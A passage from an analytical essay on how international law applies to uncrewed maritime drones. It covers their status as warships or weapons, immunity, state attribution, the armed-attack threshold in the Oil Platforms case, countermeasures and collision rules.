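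Scholars disagree about what the crew requirement is for. The requirement goes back to 1907 rules that separated navies from privateers, private ships that governments had licensed to plunder. The article *From technology to law* concludes that a crew must be physically aboard, and that an armed drone without one is a weapon, comparable to a mine or torpedo. Marine Technology News argues from the same history that the rule was meant to guarantee state control, which a disciplined crew ashore could provide. This second reading seems better for a boat that naval personnel steer from shore, because they are as accountable as sailors on a bridge, but it is less convincing for a boat that nobody supervises.

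The *Newport Manual*, a 2025 guide to the law of naval warfare, accepts that warships may be autonomous but classifies expendable boats full of explosives as weapons. *From technology to law* objects that the definition of a warship in Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not mention explosives or expendability. Ukraine, which has used such boats more successfully than anyone, generally calls them drones or weapons and does not seem to have registered them as ships.

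| View of a state's drone | Who takes it | What it implies for another state that seizes the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Immune state property, and possibly a warship | United States | The seizure is unlawful, even in the seizing state's own territorial sea |
| A warship, if the state controls and disciplines its operators | UK Ministry of Defence | The same |
| An unidentified object | China, in 2016 | A passing ship may pick it up for safety and examine it |
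| A weapon | *From technology to law* | The drone has no right of passage, and its immunity is uncertain |
| It depends on the craft | RSIS | Much depends on how the owner classified it beforehand |

### Immunity needs an owner

Whether a drone is a warship matters less for seizure than it may seem from the debate, because Article 96 gives the same immunity as a warship's on the high seas to any ship that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government work. The rule also applies in exclusive economic zones. A coast guard's patrol drone would therefore be immune if it counted as a ship. Fletcher and colleagues report that Britain registered 23 uncrewed craft as vessels in 2021 alone, which should make it easier to argue that such a drone is a ship.

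A small glider is less likely to count as a ship, so its owner may have to rely on the general immunity of state property. Chen reports the objection that this immunity has little basis in treaties, since the UN convention on the subject was not yet in force in 2025, and that drones are too new for settled custom to have formed. Pedrozo suggests treating a small craft as an extension of the warship that launched it. This would suit a glider operating beside its mother ship better than one found alone in a fishing net.

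An owner can't claim immunity for a drone without giving up deniability by admitting that it owns the drone. If nobody claims an unmarked boat, a warship may stop and board it as a ship without nationality, and Baker notes that law-enforcement vessels can confiscate uncrewed craft once they have established that the craft are stateless. The need to admit ownership may be one reason why nobody asked Indonesia to return the Selayar glider.

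In a foreign territorial sea, Article 20 requires underwater vehicles to travel on the surface and show their flag. Gathering intelligence against the coastal state is also incompatible with innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross these waters. A glider that surveys Indonesian territorial waters while submerged therefore breaks the rules, whoever owns it. But if it is an immune government craft, Indonesia may only be able to order it out and complain to its owner.

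The law on surveillance in the exclusive economic zone is disputed. Pedrozo considers intelligence gathering there clearly lawful because UNCLOS forbids it only in the territorial sea, but Chen lists Malaysia, Brazil, Iran and Bangladesh among the countries that oppose it. Marine scientific research in the zone requires the coastal state's consent, which researchers must seek at least six months ahead. The United States distinguishes research from military surveys by their purpose, although both may use the same instruments to measure the same water. In the American view, a university would need Manila's permission to send a glider through the Philippine zone, but a navy would not.

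### When is a drone's act the state's act?

Legal analysis usually starts with the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts treat much of their content as customary law, although the articles are not a treaty. Under them, a state is responsible for its own organs, such as its navy and coast guard, and for bodies it empowers to exercise governmental authority. It is also responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

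**A coast guard's drone** is the easiest case to attribute. The coast guard is an organ of the state, so its conduct counts as the state's even if an officer exceeded orders. The same should hold when the coast guard deploys software that malfunctions. The malfunction may still affect whether the state broke a rule, particularly one that depends on intent.

The Commission's articles excuse a state when an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance impossible. But the excuse fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or it had accepted the risk. A state could hardly rely on the excuse for a fault it knew about and left unrepaired. It would have a better case if an outsider had hacked the boat despite its reasonable precautions.

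**A militia's drone** is harder to attribute to a state. Pedrozo argues that China is responsible for its maritime militia on several grounds, including the militia's place in the military chain of command. The argument covers what Pedrozo calls "official acts", but militiamen also work as fishermen. If a militia member's drone hit a Philippine boat, Beijing could say that the owner was using it to look for fish and not for official duties.

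The target would then have to prove that the state controlled what happened. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a Nicaraguan rebel force, and had helped choose their targets. The court still did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. Subsidy records and evidence of militia training would probably not be enough either, unless the target could show that the vessel was on militia duty at the time.

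**A private company's drone** is not normally the state's responsibility, even if the company depends on government contracts. A Seasats boat filmed a Chinese destroyer in June 2026, and to hold the United States responsible, China would need evidence that Washington had ordered or directed the voyage. A boat on commercial business has no sovereign immunity, which makes it easier to detain lawfully, but the detaining state would still need jurisdiction over what the boat was doing. The flag state has a separate duty to supervise ships on its register, which it can breach without having ordered anything they did.

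A government can become responsible for a private act by adopting it afterwards. Students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and the court did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act. The occupation became Iran's act once the country's leaders approved it and decided to keep the hostages to put pressure on Washington. Praise alone does not make a government responsible. Xi Jinping's visit to the Tanmen militia in 2013 honoured the unit, but it did not make China responsible for everything the unit's members had done. If a government published a company's footage and claimed the voyage as its own operation, it would find it much harder to deny responsibility.

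### From a use of force to an armed attack

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. It distinguished them by scale and effects, and suggested that a mere frontier incident would not qualify. Arming rebels could be an unlawful use of force, but it was not an armed attack. A state can therefore be the victim of illegal force without a right to use force in reply.

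The International Court of Justice (2003) applied this distinction at sea in the Oil Platforms case. On 16 October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a US-flagged Kuwaiti tanker, off Kuwait and injured six crew members. Three days later, American naval forces warned the people on an Iranian oil platform to leave and then destroyed most of it. They also attacked a second platform, which a Pentagon spokesman reportedly described as a "target of opportunity". Iran sued, and the United States argued that it had acted in self-defence.

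The United States argued that Iran had fired a Chinese-made Silkworm missile from the Fao peninsula, Iraqi territory that Iranian forces had captured. Iran replied that the launch sites it had taken there did not work, and that Iraq could have fired the missile to draw other countries into the war. Because the United States had the burden of proof, the court had to decide only whether the evidence against Iran was sufficient, not which country was responsible.

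The evidence had gaps at almost every step. The United States had recovered no fragments of the missile, so it relied on an analysis of pieces from earlier attacks, which the court found suggestive but no more. The court did not think the satellite pictures were clear enough to show Iranian launching equipment on the peninsula. In a statement given ten years later, a Kuwaiti officer reported seeing a missile pass overhead, but not its launch or impact. The English version of the statement gave the missile's direction, but the Arabic version, which the officer had also signed, did not.

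The United States also pointed to a threat Iran's president had made three months earlier and to shipping publications that blamed Iran. The court held that a general threat did not prove who had carried out a later attack, and that the publications were secondary evidence. It concluded that the United States had not proved an Iranian armed attack.

Even proof of who fired the missile might not have been enough. The court reasoned that a missile launched from so far away could not have been aimed at the Sea Isle City in particular, only programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. By the same reasoning, if a state released an autonomous boat to attack whatever tanker it found, the country whose flag the tanker flew might struggle to show that the attack was directed at that country. A future court might well avoid this result, which seems a poor one because an attacker would gain from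 not choosing a target.

The second part of the case concerned a mine that the American frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck near Bahrain on 14 April 1988. Four days later, US forces attacked two more Iranian oil complexes as part of a larger operation. Divers had found other moored mines in the area with Iranian serial numbers. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because both Iran and Iraq had been laying mines. It did not rule out that mining a single warship could justify self-defence, but held that the United States had not shown that Iran was responsible for this mine.

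The United States had also presented the attack on the tanker as the latest in a series. According to the International Court of Justice's own summary of *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), the incidents did not seem to amount to an armed attack on the United States even when taken together. This reasoning weakens the argument of a target state that wants to count many small acts of coercion as one armed attack. It does not rule that argument out, because the court was judging a particular list of incidents, some of which had not been directed at the United States.

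The court therefore rejected the American claim of self-defence. It still awarded Iran nothing, because the attacks had not breached the only rule the court could enforce, a treaty guarantee of free commerce between the two countries.

With uncrewed craft, too, identifying the maker would often not identify the user. Seeing the launch, as American forces said they did with an Iranian mine-laying boat in November 2026, is much stronger evidence of who used the craft than a serial number.

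Pedrozo calls both judgments dubious. The United States, among others, holds that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defence, and Pedrozo argues that the court's distinction invites coercers to stay just below the threshold for an armed attack. Pedrozo also thinks ramming or water cannon can amount to an armed attack if it causes serious injury, death or major damage. On that test, the maiming of a Filipino sailor in 2024 might have qualified, although Manila said it did not. Pedrozo gives little weight to one advantage of the court's approach. If every illegal use of force, however minor, could justify shooting, states could lawfully escalate many more encounters at sea.

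*From technology to law* suggests that violence against a drone could amount to an armed attack on its owner if the drone counts as a warship, whereas destroying one that counts as a weapon would not in itself. The court has not ruled on such a case. Even on the American view, a state may use only necessary and proportionate force in self-defence, so bombing people in response to an attack on an uncrewed boat would be hard to justify.

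### What a target may do below the line

A targeted state that has not suffered an armed attack can still lawfully protest, expel diplomats, cut aid or impose sanctions, provided that these measures break none of its own obligations. In its own waters, it can also enforce the law against craft that have no immunity, using force that is reasonable and necessary in the circumstances.

A state that is the victim of a wrongful act may also take countermeasures. These are steps that would normally be illegal, but that the law allows to make the wrongdoer comply. They must not involve the use of force and must be proportionate to the injury. Before taking them, the victim normally has to demand that the wrongdoer stop.

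Pedrozo suggests using water cannon, acoustic devices and boat traps, but warns that a water cannon can cause enough harm to count as an armed attack. Pedrozo also suggests that Japan, the Philippines and Indonesia jointly deny Chinese ships their normal rights of passage to the Pacific, but admits that China's military and economic power would make this difficult. Countermeasures are easier to keep mild against uncrewed craft, since a net around a drone's propeller injures nobody. If the drone is immune, holding it temporarily might be defensible as a countermeasure, though lawyers could disagree.

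A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country commits a wrongful act itself, even if the mistake was honest. A government therefore needs more evidence for a more severe response. The Philippine navy's findings about the five underwater vehicles are ample for a protest, but they would be a weak basis for seizing Chinese property and far from enough to justify force.

The law leaves a gap for cables outside the territorial sea. UNCLOS requires states to punish deliberate or negligent damage by ships under their flag or people under their jurisdiction, but it gives the country where a cable lands little power over a foreign ship. Finland faced this limit in the Eagle S case. Pedrozo describes a 2023 Indian law that covers offences committed abroad if they involve telecommunications equipment in India, with up to three years in prison for damage to critical networks. Such a law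 could be used to prosecute the people who sent an underwater drone, but only if investigators identified them and India could arrest them.

A target state can also bring a legal case, although its opponent can avoid much of the process. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal found that Chinese ships had broken the collision regulations near Scarborough Shoal. It declined to rule on a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal because UNCLOS lets states exclude disputes about military activities, and China had done so. China rejected the award. A coercing state that claims its drones are warships strengthens its case for immunity and may also keep disputes about them out of court.

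### Do legal gaps make escalation less predictable?

Baker starts with a coercer that weighs its likely gains against the risk of escalation. Unclear rules reduce the legal risk of trying something new with a drone. They also leave the target unsure which responses are available, so its reaction is harder for the coercer to predict. Each act may be small enough to ignore, but together they can exhaust the target's patience at a point neither side could have identified beforehand. Baker compares this to a curve approaching a boundary that may be faint or invisible.

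RSIS gives an example of how a state might exploit the gap. State A uses drones to block shipping lanes but never says whether they are ships or weapons, which makes it harder for State B to justify acting against them.

Baker accepts that nobody can trace escalation directly to legal gaps, and that uncrewed craft might have a calming effect overall. Baker's main real-world example is China's pressure on its neighbours in the South China Sea, nearly all of which has come from crewed ships. The rules on dangerous manoeuvres by crewed ships are clear, and a tribunal has applied them to China, yet ramming has continued. This suggests that filling the legal gaps for uncrewed craft would do little to restrain a state determined to use coercion.

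There is a good case that existing rules already cover most of what drones do. Baker reports that most scholars expect current treaties to apply to drones, as they came to apply to submarines. A state is responsible for its coast guard's drones just as it is for its cutters, and cutting a cable with a robot is just as unlawful as cutting it with an anchor. In RSIS's scenario, State B could demand that the obstruction stop and take countermeasures if it could prove the drones were State A's, whatever State A called them. The court ruled against the United States on the tanker and the mine mainly because the evidence was inadequate. Manila had ample evidence about the clash of June 2024 but chose not to treat it as an armed attack. Lack of evidence in the first case and lack of will in the second explain the outcomes better than gaps in the law do.

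Baker's argument is strongest on seizures. If one government believes it is removing a hazard and the other believes its sovereign vessel is being stolen, each will regard the other's next move as the first act of aggression. The governments involved held roughly those views in 2016 and again in 2022, when Iran took American Saildrones. Both disputes ended within days, so legal disagreement does not have to lead to escalation, although the second drew in warships.

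Legal uncertainty can also calm a dispute. A government that doesn't want to fight can describe a lost drone as equipment and ask for it back, which would be more awkward if it had already declared every drone a warship. There are too few public cases to test whether legal gaps make escalation less predictable, because researchers would have to compare incidents in which the two sides agreed on a drone's status with incidents in which they did not.

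### Rules for meeting at sea

The collision regulations, which the IMO adopted in 1972, bind nearly every seafaring country. They define a vessel broadly enough to include most uncrewed surface craft. Fletcher and colleagues list four rules that cause difficulty for boats with nobody aboard:

- Rule 2 makes the owner, master and crew responsible for compliance and for taking the precautions of ordinary good seamanship.
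- Rule 5 requires a proper look-out "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means.
- Rule 8 governs action to avoid a collision.
- Rule 18 sets out which kinds of vessel must keep clear of which others.

Cameras, microphones and radar might satisfy the look-out requirement in Rule 5, especially with a remote operator watching. Fletcher and colleagues expect courts to hold such a system to the same standard as a human look-out, and courts have previously found that relying too heavily on technology is poor seamanship. Rule 18 requires other vessels to keep clear of one that cannot manoeuvre properly, so a coercer could abuse it by having a drone signal that it was out of control and waiting for other vessels to move.

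A drone must also be able to answer other ships. Pedrozo says that uncrewed craft using rights of passage must be able to respond to a coastal state's questions, either with prepared replies or by relaying them to an operator. States disagree about whether the duty to help people in distress applies to uncrewed vessels. The United States holds that it does, but some other states think a boat with no crew is incapable of it. Under a British industry code, operators should do their best to alert the rescue services. A drone that hit the Gem-Ver and immediately sent a distress call would have helped the crew more than the trawler did.

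The IMO has been working on a code for autonomous ships. Baker expected it to take effect in 2032 and to deal mainly with safety, pollution and liability, so it will do little about deliberate coercion.

Navies have additional rules for encounters with each other. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which about twenty Pacific navies approved in 2014, sets common radio phrases and signals and advises captains not to aim weapons or fire-control radar at other ships. China and the South-East Asian states agreed in 2016 to apply it in the South China Sea. The code is voluntary and covers naval ships and aircraft, but not the coast guards and militias that carry out most grey-zone confrontations.

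The United States and the Soviet Union signed a stricter, binding agreement in 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres and several collisions, and Russia inherited it. It bans mock attacks on the other side's ships, requires warning of dangerous activities, and provides for regular meetings where officers review incidents privately. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships. But the agreement covers only "manned" aircraft and defines a warship by its disciplined crew, so the dispute over Article 29 comes up here too.

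In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Lauren Kahn made a similar proposal in 2023. No governments are publicly known to have negotiated such an agreement.

| Rules | Status | Problem they could solve | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision regulations | Binding almost everywhere | Which vessel should give way | Deliberate coercion, and how software should meet duties written for people |
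| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea | Voluntary | Misunderstandings between navies | Coast guards and militias |
| 1972 incidents agreement | Binding on the United States and Russia | Mock attacks and dangerous manoeuvres | China, and uncrewed aircraft |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Proposal | Unexplained behaviour by uncrewed craft | Craft that nobody admits owning |

A new agreement would be most useful for cases like the drone that loses its radio link and turns across a cutter's bow. Governments could require a boat that has lost its link to show a particular light and either stop or hold a steady course away from other ships, instead of heading straight for home. They could also set a minimum distance for uncrewed craft, open a direct line for reporting an out-of-control boat, and agree which records to exchange after a near miss. If a boat then cut across a cutter's bow without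 showing the light, its owner would find it harder to blame a lost link.

Such rules would help most when neither side wanted the incident. The Soviet and American navies had a common interest in avoiding accidents, and each could harass the other's ships. China has less reason to accept a minimum distance near Scarborough Shoal, where its patrols are meant to obstruct other vessels. It might be more interested if Philippine or American drones began to obstruct Chinese ships. An agreement would also have to include coast guards and any militia craft that governments were willing to acknowledge, because one that covered only navies would miss most of the encounters there.
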